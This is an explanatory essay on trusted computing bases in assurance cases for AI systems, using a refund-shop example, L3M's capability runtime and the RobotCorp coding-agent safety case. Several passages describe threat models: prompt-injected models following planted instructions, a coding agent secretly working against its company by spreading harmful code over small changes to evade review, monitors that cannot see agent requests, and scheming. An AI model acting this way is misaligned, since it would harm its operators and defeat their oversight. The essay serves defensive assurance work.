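# Trusted computing bases in AI assurance cases: naming what is assumed, and saying what is not claimed

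## What an assurance case and a trusted computing base are

An assurance case is a documented argument, supported by evidence, that a system has a stated property in a stated setting. Engineers write such cases for railway signalling, medical devices and nuclear plants, and AI developers have started to write them too. In computer security, a system's trusted computing base (TCB) is the hardware, firmware (low-level software built into devices) and software whose failure could break the system's security policy. The idea is relevant to assurance cases because every case relies on something it does not establish, such as that a compiler works correctly or that a person who approves payments is reliable. Readers need to know what a case assumes in order to judge what it is worth.

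### Claim, argument, evidence

The claim is the statement about the system that somebody wants to support. The evidence is whatever they can put on the table, such as a test report or a proof, and the argument explains why that evidence supports that claim. Take an invented shop that lets a language model answer complaints and propose refunds:

- Claim: the shop never pays a refund above $200 without approval from a member of staff.
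- Argument: every refund passes through one small program, which rejects any amount above $200 that carries no approval, whatever the model proposes.
- Evidence: a machine-checked proof of the rejection rule, and a review of the configuration showing that no other program can reach the payment account.

Those three lines omit much of what the case depends on. The proof is about source code, so the case also depends on the compiler having translated that code faithfully. The rule requires an approval, so the case depends on nobody else being able to use staff accounts. It does not depend on the member of staff having read the complaint, because the claim is only about approval. If the shop had claimed that it never pays a large refund to a fraudster, the case would also depend on that employee's attention.

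Software certifiers have historically checked how developers worked more than what they built. In *A Direct Path to Dependable Software*, Jackson (2009) argued that nobody had good enough evidence to infer a system's quality from the practices used to build it. He gave the example of a radiotherapy machine in Panama, certified by the US Food and Drug Administration, whose poorly engineered software led to fatal overdoses in 2001. He wanted developers to state the critical properties of their system and give direct evidence that the system had them. When he wrote, Britain's Ministry of Defence asked its contractors for cases of this kind, but American certifiers did not.

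Jackson asked that a case be auditable, complete and sound. To be auditable, a case should take an outsider much less effort to check than it took to build. *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007), the National Research Council study on which he based the article, puts the ratio at ten to one or better. Completeness matters most here. A complete case notes every assumption the developer has left unjustified, so that the certifier knows who will answer for it, such as the maker of the compiler or the organisation that trains the users. Where a product has no particular customer, the assumptions become disclaimers, such as a warning that an infusion pump may fail under water. Jackson was suspicious of assumptions that merely make the case simpler and that nobody else can easily substantiate. For example, he would not trust an analysis of a C program that assumes the program never reads or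 writes past the end of an array if nobody can readily check that assumption.

Long assurance cases are hard to follow in prose, so people often draw them as diagrams. Weaver, Despotou and colleagues write in *Combining software evidence* that a structured notation lets developers see which items of evidence they need and lets reviewers judge whether the set is complete. In Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), developed at the University of York, the writer draws claims (called "goals") as rectangles, breaks them down through strategies and ends each branch in an item of evidence. The writer draws an assumption as an oval marked with the letter A and attaches it to the goal or strategy that needs it. The assumption then applies to everything beneath that goal or strategy.

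Claims, Arguments, Evidence (CAE), from the London consultancy Adelard, has no symbol for assumptions among its basic three. A writer usually puts an assumption into a side-claim, which states what must be true for a step of the argument to work, or into an ordinary claim with nothing underneath it. The GSN oval is easier to find on the page, but a CAE claim with no support looks unfinished, so a reviewer will probably ask about it. Neither notation helps with assumptions the writer never noticed.

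### The Orange Book

Computer security faced this problem in the late 1960s, when many people had remote access to shared US military computers that held classified information. In October 1972, James P. Anderson & Co., in a planning study for the Air Force, proposed the reference monitor, a mechanism that checks every attempt by a program to reach data against a list of what the program's user may do. The study required the mechanism to be tamper-proof, impossible to bypass, and small enough to analyse and test completely.

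By the end of the 1970s the phrase "trusted computing base" was in use. *Specification of a Trusted Computing Base (TCB)*, a report for the research organisation MITRE (Nibaldi, 1979), defined it as all the access control mechanisms of an operating system. The US Department of Defense made the idea official with its *Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria* (1985), usually called the Orange Book. A first version came out on 15 August 1983, according to the National Computer Security Center's *Guidelines for Writing Trusted Facility Manuals*, and the Department adopted it as a standard, with a few changes, in December 1985.

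The Orange Book (1985) defines a TCB as "the totality of protection mechanisms within a computer system", including hardware, firmware and software, which together enforce a security policy. Its glossary entry adds that correct enforcement depends only on the mechanisms inside the TCB and on administrators entering the right parameters, such as a user's clearance. The TCB therefore relies on people who are outside it.

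If the TCB works correctly, the policy holds even when the software outside it is faulty or hostile. The Department of Defense wrote that in the strongest products, most of the components could be completely untrusted. The TCB should be small because of Anderson's last requirement. Somebody has to analyse and test all of it, and the more code it contains, the harder it is to be confident that the mechanism always runs and that nobody can alter it.

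According to the Orange Book, when a manufacturer adds security to an existing system, the TCB spreads over much of that system. Evaluators then have to rely mostly on test results, and no test procedure can be exhaustive for something so complex. Such products fell into the lower classes of a scale that ran from D up to A. The Department used the term "TCB" both for a small security kernel (the core that implements a reference monitor) and for an entire computer system in which nobody had separated the protective part from the rest. Saying that a product "has a TCB" therefore tells a buyer almost nothing. The buyer needs to know what is in the TCB and why anyone should believe that those parts work. On the second point, the Department wanted the basis for trusting the mechanisms documented clearly enough for outsiders to examine the evidence, which is close to asking for an assurance case.

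### Trusted and trustworthy

A component is trusted if the design depends on it, so that its failure breaks the policy, whether or not anyone has examined it. A component is trustworthy if there is evidence that gives people good reason to rely on it. In the refund shop, an unexamined plug-in that can issue approvals would be trusted. A well-tested thermometer in the server room is trustworthy but not trusted, since no refund depends on it.

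A component that is trusted but not trustworthy is a problem. Engineers can address it by collecting better evidence about the component, or by changing the design so that its failure no longer matters. In everyday English, "we trust our cloud provider" can mean that the provider has earned confidence, or only that the company would be in serious trouble if the provider failed. A list of trusted components is more a list of liabilities than of endorsements. Shortening it is an improvement only if the design has changed, because removing an entry that looks embarrassing leaves the system just as exposed.

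### One base for each claim

The Orange Book dealt with secrecy, under one policy for a whole machine, but most claims in an assurance case are about something else. Jackson pointed out that a dependable system does not need the same level of confidence in all its properties. A radiotherapy machine may be out of service for a while but must never overdose a patient, and an online shop may show the wrong advertisement but must not bill the wrong amount. If a critical property depends on one component, engineers can concentrate on that component, but if it depends on code scattered through the system, all of the code becomes critical. He concluded that the cost of assurance should vary with the extent and complexity of the critical properties, not with the size of the system.

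He also thought that developers should look for those properties in the world rather than in the code. In radiotherapy, the patient must not receive an excessive dose, and calculating the beam settings correctly is only one step towards ensuring that. The claim also depends on every device between the calculation and the patient, and often on a person. An air traffic system cannot prevent a collision if a pilot is determined to cause one, so its designers must assume that no pilot is. Jackson advised treating operators as components of the system whenever its dependability rests on assumptions about them. He similarly criticised the Common Criteria, an international scheme for certifying security, for concentrating on functions labelled as security functions when many attacks succeed through functions that nobody had thought of in that way.

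In slides from the following year, Jackson (2010) connected this approach to "small trusted bases", one for each critical property. Kang and Jackson (2010) formalized the idea in *Dependability Arguments with Trusted Bases*. They deliberately left out the word "computing" because a requirement may depend on operators, business processes and the physical world. They divide a system into machines, which engineers build to meet a specification, and domains, which are given and which engineers can only make assumptions about. The trusted base of a requirement is the set of machines and domains responsible for establishing it, however the rest of the system behaves.

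The definition is short enough to write down. Let D be the set of domains, M the machines, R the requirements, and OK the set of all those whose property holds: domains that meet their assumptions, machines that meet their specifications, requirements that the system satisfies. The traditional argument for a system is

(D ∪ M) ⊆ OK ⇒ R ⊆ OK

which means that if every part works, every requirement holds. Writing TB(r) for the trusted base of a requirement r, Kang and Jackson want

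for every r in R: TB(r) ⊆ OK ⇒ r ∈ OK

which means that each requirement holds as long as its own base works, even if everything else fails. Nothing in the second formula prevents a lazy analyst from putting the whole system into TB(r), and that turns it back into the first. A small base has to come from the design.

Kang and Jackson's running example is a program that copies a file from one computer to another. In the simplest design, the copy is right only if both file systems, the sending and receiving programs, and the network all work. In a better design, the sending program also sends a hash, a short fingerprint computed from the file. The receiving program stores the file, reads it back from the disk, computes the fingerprint again and compares the two. The requirement is now weaker, because the copy may be wrong as long as the receiver detects the error, but Kang and Jackson expected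 the two programs alone to be enough to guarantee it.

They checked this with Alloy, a tool that exhaustively searches a model for counterexamples, but only up to a size the user sets (here, five objects of each kind). Alloy found a counterexample in which the sender's file system supplies the wrong file, and the programs then copy that file correctly and confirm that the fingerprints match. So they had to add the sender's file system to the trusted computing base.

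In the next counterexample, the network loses a block, the receiver's disk ends up with the wrong contents, and the disk then misreads those contents in a way that produces the right fingerprint. Kang and Jackson could have added the receiver's file system to the base. Instead, they judged the coincidence extremely unlikely, given a good hash function, and wrote its absence into the model as a fact. This seems sensible, but an assumption made this way can be overlooked, because the argument depends on it and adding it does not enlarge the base. They were aware of this, and wanted a domain expert, such as a designer of hash functions, to examine every such fact.

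The same system has a different trusted computing base for a different requirement. Suppose a mismatch between fingerprints must always mean that the copy failed, so that the receiver never requests a file again unnecessarily. The network might damage the fingerprint but leave the file intact, so this requirement also depends on the network, and ultimately on every part of the system.

| What must hold | Trusted base |
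|---|---|
| Simple design: the copy matches the original | Both programs, both file systems, the network |
| With fingerprints: the copy matches, or the receiver detects an error | Both programs, the sender's file system |
| With fingerprints: a mismatch means that the copy is wrong | Both programs, both file systems, the network |

Kang and Jackson also compared two voting systems and found that the number of entries in each trusted base was a poor guide to which system deserved more confidence. With ordinary optical scanning, a correct result depends on the check-in desk, the voters, the scanner and the official who reports the tally. Scantegrity, an add-on that gives each voter a code for looking up the vote afterwards, replaces the scanner and the official with a tabulating program and an auditor, so both lists have four entries. But researchers had found ways to attack the scanners,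 and most of the scanner software was closed to inspection, whereas anyone may write a tabulator or act as an auditor. Kang and Jackson preferred Scantegrity for that reason, though they described their grounds for confidence as informal. The voters appear in both lists, but the argument for Scantegrity also depends on their looking up their codes.

Trusted bases therefore differ from TCBs in number and layout, as well as in the kind of property they support. A system has one TCB, normally with a protective boundary around it, but it has one trusted base for each requirement. The members of a trusted base can be far apart, like the two copying programs on their separate computers.

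### What AI adds

An AI component fits awkwardly into this scheme. Engineers build it, so it ought to count as a machine with a specification to meet, but nobody knows how to write a complete specification for a language model. A developer can fix the output format and describe in general terms how the model should behave, but cannot specify which answers are correct for every possible prompt. In Kang and Jackson's terms, no formula determines whether the model belongs in OK. It seems more honest to treat the model as a domain, like a human operator, that people make assumptions about and measure.

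A designer can keep the model out of the trusted computing base for some claims. The refund shop did this by giving the decision to a guard, a small program that checks the model's proposals. Other claims are about the model's own behaviour, for instance that it gives customers accurate answers about their rights, and such a simple guard can't support them. The case then has to include an assumption about the model, and the evidence for that assumption will mostly cover the conditions that somebody tested. A single product will often need both kinds of claim, with very different bases.

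AI tools also write code, proofs and evidence for assurance cases, including cases about systems that contain no AI. Whether such a tool joins the trusted base depends on what checks its output. Tools that write proofs need the least trust. Jackson observed, about ordinary analysis tools, that a certifier can examine a proof in isolation and so worry less about faults in the tool that produced it. The same reasoning covers a proof written by a language model. If a reliable proof checker accepts the proof, it hardly matters how the model arrived at it, and the certifier has to trust only the checker and the wording of the theorem. Similar reasoning can apply to code if somebody proves or tests it against a specification that the same tool did not write.

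Written summaries are the worst case. Suppose a model runs the tests, reads the logs and reports that everything passed, and nobody else reads the logs. The model is then part of the trusted base of every claim that cites the report, even if nobody has listed it there.

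## Stating the claim and finding what it depends on

Each claim has its own trusted base, so the analyst starts by writing down a single claim. The analyst then draws a diagram of the system and its surroundings and asks, for each part, whether the claim could fail if that part behaved arbitrarily. If it could, the part goes into the trusted base. For the next claim, the analyst can reuse the diagram but has to ask the question about every part again.

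### Writing one precise claim

The refund shop claims that it pays no refund above $200 without staff approval, but this doesn't specify whether two $150 refunds on the same order break the rule. If they do, the guard needs the order's refund history, and the database that holds it joins the trusted base. If they don't, the database can stay out, but a customer can collect a large refund in smaller amounts. Suppose the shop chooses the weaker version: no single refund above $200 leaves its account unless a member of staff has approved that amount for that order. It could weaken the claim further by promising only that somebody used a staff account. A stolen password would then no longer make the claim false, but only because the shop had promised less.

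*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) works through a larger example. RobotCorp, a fictional company whose robots share a workspace with people, wants a coding agent built on Google's Gemini 2.5 model to write software for its products. The top claim is that over the next three months the agent, including any updates made in that time, has a less than 1 in 10,000 chance of causing unacceptable harm. Unacceptable harm means a loss of more than $10 million, any death, or more than one casualty, measured over the lifetime of the products. "The agent" means a particular combination of model version, scaffold (the software around the model) and permissions. If any of these changes, the agent may only propose code until it passes validation again.

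These definitions are specific enough that a reader can find things to object to. One worker with a crushed hand does not count as unacceptable harm. The claim covers three months, but the definition counts harm over a product's lifetime, so it presumably includes a death caused in a robot's fifth year by code from the second month. Barrett and colleagues also acknowledge that they have no derivation for the figure of 1 in 10,000.

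### Drawing the system and its surroundings

Safety depends on where a system operates as well as on how it works. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, give this as the reason the US Federal Aviation Administration certifies aircraft, engines and propellers but never software on its own. They warn that complex systems fail when engineers draw the system's boundary too narrowly, around the equipment or, with AI, around the algorithm. By their account, the trouble in modern aircraft accidents has been in the safety requirements, never in a failure to verify the system against them. In the fatal Boeing 737 crashes, for example, nobody had dealt properly with the possible failure of a single sensor.

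The drawing should therefore include the people who use and run the system, the services it calls and the physical things it affects. It should also show every connection between them, because a misbehaving part can do damage only through its connections. Barrett and colleagues add that the description should record how the system can change during the period the claim covers. A simple way is to write beside each part who can replace or reconfigure it.

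### Asking what happens if a part behaves arbitrarily

The test follows from Kang and Jackson's definition, which lets everything outside the base misbehave. "Arbitrarily" means the worst that the part's connections allow, including whatever an attacker in control of it would choose to do. How likely this is doesn't matter yet. Likelihood matters later, when somebody decides how much evidence each member of the base needs. For the refund shop, part of the exercise might look like this:

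| Part | Worst it could do | Could the claim fail? |
|---|---|---|
| Language model | Propose any refund for any reason | No, the guard still checks the amount |
| Guard | Pass every refund | Yes |
| Date-formatting library inside the guard | Change the amount in memory after the check | Yes |
| Approval screen | Show $50 when the request is for $500 | Yes, because nobody has approved $500 |
| Staff login service | Accept a stranger as an employee | Yes |
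| Order database | Invent past orders and refunds | No, unless the claim limits the total paid on an order |

The library belongs in the trusted computing base because it runs in the same process as the guard and can access the guard's memory. It is easy to overlook because its job has nothing to do with refunds. The developers could take it out of the base if they moved it into a separate process that could not access the guard's memory, and if the guard used its output only for display.

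Checking the parts one at a time can miss dependencies when a system contains backups. Suppose the shop installs a second guard on another machine, and every refund needs approval from both. If one guard misbehaves, the other still blocks any refund that would violate the claim, so the analyst leaves both out of the base. But if both misbehave together, the claim fails. After sorting the parts, the analyst should therefore check whether the claim could fail if everything outside the base misbehaved at once. If it could, the analyst has to put something back in the base. Here either guard would be enough, so the same claim can have more than one adequate base.

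If the analyst argues instead that two guards will rarely fail together, and the case relies on their failures being independent, it should list that independence as a separate assumption. In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) explain that two systems that each fail once in 10,000 demands would fail together once in 100 million if their failures were independent, but they know of no feasible way to validate that independence. Both systems may fail in the same situations because some situations are simply hard.

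When a claim contains a probability, as RobotCorp's does, the analyst has to ask whether a misbehaving part could push the probability of unacceptable harm above 1 in 10,000.

### Parts that get missed

Analysts usually start from the developers' architecture diagram, which shows what the developers built but often leaves out what they configured, bought or inherited.

Lists of what a claim depends on often omit network settings. The shop's guard protects the payment account only if no other program can reach the account, and that may depend on one firewall rule. If an administrator relaxes the rule to fix an urgent problem, the proof about the guard remains correct but the claim may be false. An old access key left in a test script can have the same effect.

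Identity systems tend to include more than the login service. The help desk can reset an employee's password, and the personnel system supplies the list of current employees. If either behaves arbitrarily, a stranger can approve refunds. Outside services are also easy to overlook. The payment company may offer a web page where anyone with the right password can issue a refund by hand, bypassing the guard. If the shop also sells in euros, the service that supplies exchange rates affects which amounts count as $200.

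Update channels matter because anyone who can replace a part can make it do anything. Bloomfield and Rushby, in their paper on where assurance might go wrong, ask how the provider of an AI service distributes updates, and recall the 2024 CrowdStrike crash, when a faulty update to a security product disabled Windows computers around the world. If the shop's guard installs new versions of its libraries automatically, the people and machines that publish those versions are in the trusted base. The case should also specify which version its evidence covers.

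Even a careful list of what is in the TCB can leave out a part that supplies information to the guard. *Agent Operating Systems (AOS)* (Sharma and Shah, 2026) proposes a software layer for running AI agents. It places the policy engine, the code that checks tool calls, the sandbox controls and the audit system inside the TCB, and language models and heuristic classifiers outside it. But it also lets some policy checks, such as whether data is sensitive, depend on classifiers outside the TCB. Whether this is acceptable depends on the claim. "No document labelled confidential leaves the company" can hold however badly the classifier works, but "No confidential document leaves the company" fails if the classifier misses one. For the second claim, the classifier is therefore part of the TCB, even if the architecture diagram places it outside.

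Comparing an assurance case with guidance from another field can reveal further omissions. Barrett and colleagues compared the RobotCorp case with British government guidance on the risk from human insiders, and found that they had not considered whether the agent might influence employees or help an outsider gain access. They had noticed, however, that a coding agent could interfere with the assurance process. The systems that run the tests and store the results therefore belong on the drawing, along with anyone who can give the agent permission to write to those systems.

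### Guards, or claims about the model

In a system that contains AI, the biggest decision is whether the claim should depend on how the model behaves. Bloomfield and Rushby's report on dependability distinguishes two perspectives. From the dependability perspective, engineers surround the model with guards so that the claim needs few or no assumptions about it. From the trustworthiness perspective, they train, test and restrict the model until they are willing to base the claim on its behaviour. A case can fall anywhere between the two, depending on how much it relies on the model.

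A guard keeps the model out of the trusted computing base only if its check does not depend on the model. Ordinary navigation equipment can detect whether an unmanned aircraft has left its permitted airspace, and ordinary guidance equipment can bring it back, whatever the AI flying it does. Bloomfield and Rushby call such a system assuredly guarded. A self-driving car is harder to guard this way because its guard needs the positions of other road users. If these come from the car's AI perception system, even a correct check gives no assurance, because the perception data may be wrong.

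They illustrate the problem of perception with an Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. The car's sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, but its software kept reclassifying her, first as a vehicle, then as something else, then as a bicycle, and never established where she was heading. A guard that relied on the same software would have had no prediction of her path to check.

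One remedy is a backup guard with its own conventional sensors, such as automatic emergency braking. Engineers can assure it, but its responses are crude and it covers only some of the hazards. San Francisco has reported dozens of incidents in which robotaxis got in the way of emergency services, which a braking system does not prevent. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest adding an AI-based safety system that acts earlier, so that the car rarely needs the emergency brake, while the assurance depends on the backup guard. Sometimes it is better to change the plan, for example by running a shuttle bus on its own track, where it does not need sophisticated perception.

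A guard on a language model works well when the rule concerns structured data, such as an amount or an email address, or when an answer is hard to produce but easy to check. Judgements about meaning are harder. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of a model that may be racially biased even though its data doesn't record race. To detect the bias, a guard might need its own machine learning to infer race, and the claim would then depend on that component.

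Where a guard is possible, it can support a claim that holds for every output of the model, including outputs chosen by an attacker. Bhattarai and Vu (2026), in *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries*, argue that training can't support such a claim. A language model receives its instructions and any untrusted documents in one stream of text, so an attacker can write a document that imitates an instruction. Their proof is only a sketch and does not show that a particular model is easy to fool, but it gives a good reason not to base a guarantee against attackers on the model's ability to tell instructions from data.

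Instead, the model in their design proposes an action from a fixed list, and a conventional program allows or denies it. They prove that no output from the model can cause a denied action if the program is correct and every action passes through it. The theorem follows almost directly from those conditions, so nearly all the assurance work is showing that they hold. The program's decision also depends on the user's identity and other context, so whatever supplies that information belongs in the trusted computing base.

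A guard cannot show that a permitted action was wise. Bhattarai and Vu distinguish authorization security, meaning the system carries out no forbidden action, from overall safety. Someone authorized to send email can still send a harmful message. In the refund shop, the model could pay $199 to every fraudster and nothing to any honest customer without breaking the $200 rule.

If the shop wants to claim that refunds usually go to people who deserve them, it has to put the model in the base and take the trustworthiness perspective. How well this works depends on how much confidence the claim needs. For a shop, a large and representative trial might be enough. Bloomfield and Rushby accept that statistical testing, alongside other measures, can contribute adequate assurance when no life or critical asset is at immediate risk. But statistical testing alone cannot support a very demanding claim.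 If all we know is that a system has run for some number of hours without failing, it has only about an even chance of running that long again without failing. To support the rate required of critical aircraft functions, one failure in a billion hours, engineers would have to test for around 115,000 years.

### L3M, a runtime that does not trust its model

*L3M* (Eisenach, George and colleagues, 2026) describes a system from Amazon that applies the dependability perspective extensively. L3M is a runtime for AI agents, the software that turns a model's requests into actions such as editing a file. Its developers wrote it in Lean 4, a programming language and proof checker, so that they could prove theorems about the code that actually runs.

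A person gives an agent a "grant", a record of what it may do. When the agent starts, L3M creates a token for each permission in the grant, and each token carries its own limits, such as the directories the agent may write to or the web hosts it may contact. Any operation that touches files, the network or another program takes a token as an argument, so a tool without the right token cannot express the request. The code that carries out the operation then checks the token's limits again. An agent can write new tools for itself, but those tools work only with tokens the agent already holds. It can also start other agents, but only with grants no wider than its own.

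Eisenach and colleagues assume that an attacker has planted instructions in something the model reads, and that the model follows them, whatever they are. This is the arbitrary-behaviour test applied to the model. The design is meant to ensure that even then the model can do only what its grant allows.

They do not trust the model, the results that tools return, the contents of any code repository, the files that give agents their instructions and personalities, or any plug-in. They do trust the person who writes the first grant and answers requests for approval. They also trust Lean's compiler and its kernel, which checks proofs; six small C files that make requests to the operating system; the Linux kernel, which carries out those requests; and four ordinary programs, including Git, which stores all of the agents' state, and one that cuts a command off from the network. Finally, they trust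 a fixed set of certificate authorities, which vouch for the identity of websites, and the interface through which L3M calls the model.

The remaining entries are the settings and the ledger of grants in the "hub", the Git repository that a group of agents shares. L3M relies on these being changed only by people, L3M itself and agents with a permission called "wild", which allows unrestricted access to the machine. The model is outside the trusted base only as long as nobody gives it that permission, because an agent that has it could rewrite the record of what it may do.

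This list is unusually specific, but it omits some of what the design depends on. For example, it leaves out the program that inspects the code at every build. The claim that nobody can forge a token depends on that program, because a forged token could get through if the program behaved arbitrarily. Other dependencies appear elsewhere in the paper. The modules that perform operations are trusted, the software that runs containers has to enforce the plan it receives (one of L3M's named assumptions), and Amazon's cloud service, not L3M, checks which roles an agent's credentials allow. The list also omits the hardware.

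Listing the model's interface as trusted seems odd when nobody trusts the model itself. If the interface returned arbitrary text, L3M would be no worse off than with a hijacked model, so the limits on file access should still hold. But a claim about secrecy does depend on the interface, because the company behind it receives everything the agent sends to the model. A single list for the whole system cannot show which claims depend on the interface.

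L3M's theorems also do not show whether the model should have done what it did. The runtime classes an action as "tame" if it can undo the action or if a token has limited the action's reach in advance, and the agent performs tame actions without review. Eisenach and colleagues write that "a tame action taken for a bad reason is still tame", and they do not claim that the code an agent writes is correct.

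The model solves fewer tasks within such limits. On 37 tasks from Terminal-Bench, a set of exercises for coding agents, L3M solved 41.7% within three attempts when the model could run shell commands without review, and 27.0% when it could use only tame tools. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, solved 59.5% with the same underlying model and its permission checks switched off. Eisenach and colleagues say that L3M needs tuning before it performs comparably to Claude Code, so the drop from 41.7% to 27.0% is a better measure of the restriction's effect. The sample is small, and the size of the drop would probably change with better tools.

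### RobotCorp, and relying on a model without assuring it

The RobotCorp team first considered letting the company use Gemini 2.5 generally, and concluded they could not make the case for it. They then limited the use to writing product code and expanded the system to include the development process and the robots. The assured boundary now contains the model as RobotCorp has configured it, the controls that monitor its code, changes to the robots that limit the damage from bad code, and monitoring for attacks on the company's other systems.

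Barrett and colleagues place outside the boundary what the case relies on but does not assure: the base Gemini 2.5 agent as supplied, the internet and the wider network, RobotCorp's corporate functions, laws and regulators, and the person who makes the decision. The case therefore depends on a model it cannot assure, whereas L3M's developers list the model among the things their guarantees don't depend on. Barrett and colleagues' description is probably more realistic for a company that buys its model from somebody else, but it leaves unclear what the case needs the model to do, or not do.

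The controls answer part of that question. The case assumes that the agent may be working against RobotCorp, writes code at least as well as the company's best reviewer, knows the review process in full and can spread an attack over many small changes. The physical limits on the robots are supposed to hold whatever the code does. But RobotCorp would measure the checks on the code by planting harmful changes and counting how many get caught, so the result applies to the agent only if the agent is no better at hiding harmful code than the people who planted the changes. That assumption about the model should have its own entry in the trusted base. Another branch of the argument depends on the model directly, because it claims that Gemini 2.5 lacks the ability to scheme (to pursue hidden aims of its own). Barrett and colleagues expect to remove that branch. They have not yet gathered evidence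 for the new controls, and they present the case as support for a decision to keep investing in it, not to deploy the agent.

The branch about scheming comes from a safety case that Google DeepMind wrote for its own use of the model inside Google. DeepMind could therefore assume that Google's staff and systems were overseeing the model. A customer who buys the model does not get that oversight, so the same argument is missing part of its trusted base when applied to RobotCorp.

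## Separating what is proved, what is tested and what is assumed

As well as listing what a claim depends on, the analyst has to say which properties have been proved, which have been tested and which are only assumed, so that readers can judge how much confidence each deserves. Each property needs its own label because one part of a system can have properties of all three kinds. In the refund shop, the developers might have proved that the guard rejects any amount above $200 without an approval, tested that it can handle a busy afternoon, and assumed that nobody can alter its configuration file.

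### What each label permits

A proof covers every input, including those that nobody thought of and those that an attacker chose, but it shows only that the system meets its specification. Suppose the guard's specification compares the refund amount with $200, and the shop stores delivery charges in a separate field. A $190 refund with $30 for delivery then goes out without approval, so the claim that every refund over $200 needs approval is false even though the proof is correct.

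A proof also leaves its own premises unproved. David, Guarnieri and Gervais (2026), in *Alignment Contracts for Agentic Security Systems*, study AI agents that probe websites for weaknesses. They prove in Lean, the proof checker behind L3M, that an agent never acts outside its authorised scope, provided that a monitor sees and can block every action. As with Bhattarai and Vu's theorem, somebody still has to show that the premise is true of a real machine. In one engagement the paper describes, the agent may send only two kinds of web request. A monitor inside the operating system can see that the agent has opened an encrypted connection, but not which kind of request it is sending. The monitor therefore has to sit somewhere the request is still readable, and the Lean proof does not establish that it does.

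David and colleagues also use filters to check permitted requests for harmful content. They label these filters "mitigation" and keep them separate from the guarantees they have proved, because an attacker can get around the filters.

A test covers only the conditions that somebody tried. If those conditions are a random sample of the ones that matter, the test also lets us estimate an upper limit on how often the system fails. An assumption establishes nothing, however good the reasons for believing it, and it remains a condition of the conclusion. For example, the shop pays no large refund without approval, provided that nobody has altered the configuration file. Proving other properties does not remove that condition.

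### When every test passes

Suppose the shop gives its model n complaints and staff judge every answer acceptable. If the model fails on each complaint with probability p, and the trials are independent, the probability of n passes in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper limit is the value of p at which a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

When a model completes n tests without a failure, statisticians say with 95% confidence that its failure rate is below 3/n, because any higher rate would produce a clean run less than one time in twenty. The 3 is the natural logarithm of 20 (2.996), and the approximation is good once n is above about 30. The 95% describes the method, which gives too low a limit at most 5% of the time. It isn't the probability that this particular model's failure rate is below the limit.

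With 300 clean trials, the limit is 1%. If the shop receives 10,000 complaints a year, that result is compatible with about 100 bad answers a year. With 3,000 clean trials, the limit is 0.1%, or about 10 bad answers a year. A single failure raises the limit from 3/n to about 4.7/n. If the developers fix the bad answer, they can't run the same complaints again and claim a clean result, because complaints used to improve the system are no longer a fresh sample.

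*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) applies this arithmetic to published sets of prompts designed to provoke harmful answers. A model that gives a harmful answer to one prompt in 1,000 has a 73.1% chance of giving none on the 313 prompts of StrongREJECT, one such set. The largest set in the review has 2,100 prompts, and even a result of no harmful answers on it is consistent with a rate of 0.14%. Testing RobotCorp's limit of 1 in 10,000 directly would be much harder, because each trial would be a three-month deployment and the company would need about 30,000 of them.

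Each such limit has its own chance of being too low, so a case that cites many of them is more likely to include one that is. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) suggests dividing the 5% among the limits in advance. With 20 limits, each gets 0.25%, and the limit for a clean run rises from 3/n to about 6/n.

### Where the formula fails for AI systems

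The formula needs independent trials from the population that the claim is about, and tests of AI systems often provide neither. Running one prompt a thousand times reveals little about any other prompt. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) examined zero and near-zero results in AI developers' reports. OpenAI's results came from repeated runs of a single task. Anthropic counted challenges and gave its model 30 attempts at each. In Google's Gemini report, the model had between 5 and 30 attempts, depending on the complexity of the challenge. None of these counts can simply be used as n. A bare "0%" is worse, because it may be rounded and it gives no n.

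The limit also depends on what the tester counts. *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026) reports a check of an evaluation procedure that found no false positives among 20 components, which gives an upper limit of 13.9% on the false positive rate. Counting a component again for each set of operating conditions gives 54 cases and a limit of 5.4%, but a component's results under different conditions are probably related. The paper sensibly bases its safety conclusion on the 20 components, and it makes no claim about kinds of component that it did not sample.

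A clean test run also means little if the tester would have missed the failures. Drug trials that report no side effects raise the same problem, and *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises medical researchers to ask how thoroughly the trial looked for side effects, how many patients it followed and for how long. In AI testing, another language model often does the grading, and a mistake that both models make counts as a pass. Tan (2026), in *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering*, cites Kim and colleagues (2025), who found substantially correlated errors across more than 350 language models.

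Making the trials representative is even harder. Last year's complaints were written before some customers learned that a certain phrase gets them a refund. Attackers also choose their inputs deliberately. If a model fails on one input in 10,000, an attacker who finds that input can use it every day. After the supplier updates the model, the old trials apply to a version that the shop no longer uses.

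*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) proposes an upper limit on the probability of encountering a kind of failure that testing has not revealed. The study checks the method by simulating 1,000 evaluations, each of which draws 3,000 sessions at random from the same collection of 4,961. The draws are independent and representative by construction, and the researchers can calculate the true probability. A developer testing a product before release can neither guarantee such draws nor calculate the true probability, so the simulation supports the mathematics but not the assumption that test sessions resemble real use.

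### Security software that AI agents wrote and a prover checked

*The Prover Is the Judge* (Philipp, 2026) applies labels like these to a large body of software. Philipp, who works for the German security company secunet, had AI coding agents write encryption routines, secure network protocols and a messaging client in SPARK, a subset of the Ada programming language suited to formal proof. He used OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and later Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, and saw no change in quality when he switched. The agents wrote the code, the tests and nearly all the specifications. Philipp gave strategic advice and reviewed the results, but wrote no code or proofs.

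The judge in the title is GNATprove, which turns a program and its specification into proof obligations, statements that must all be true if the program meets the specification. GNATprove passes these to automatic solvers. When a proof fails, it returns an error message, often with a counterexample, so that the agent can try again. By the end, it had proved 49,280 obligations covering about 78,000 lines of code. About a tenth of the obligations concern a data structure that a person wrote.

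The total combines very different kinds of obligations. For AES encryption and a few other modules, GNATprove proved that the code computes the function in its specification. For the network protocols and the post-quantum schemes (encryption and signatures meant to withstand quantum computers), it proved only the absence of run-time errors. That code never overflows, reads outside an array or uses a value before setting it, but it could still compute the wrong answer.

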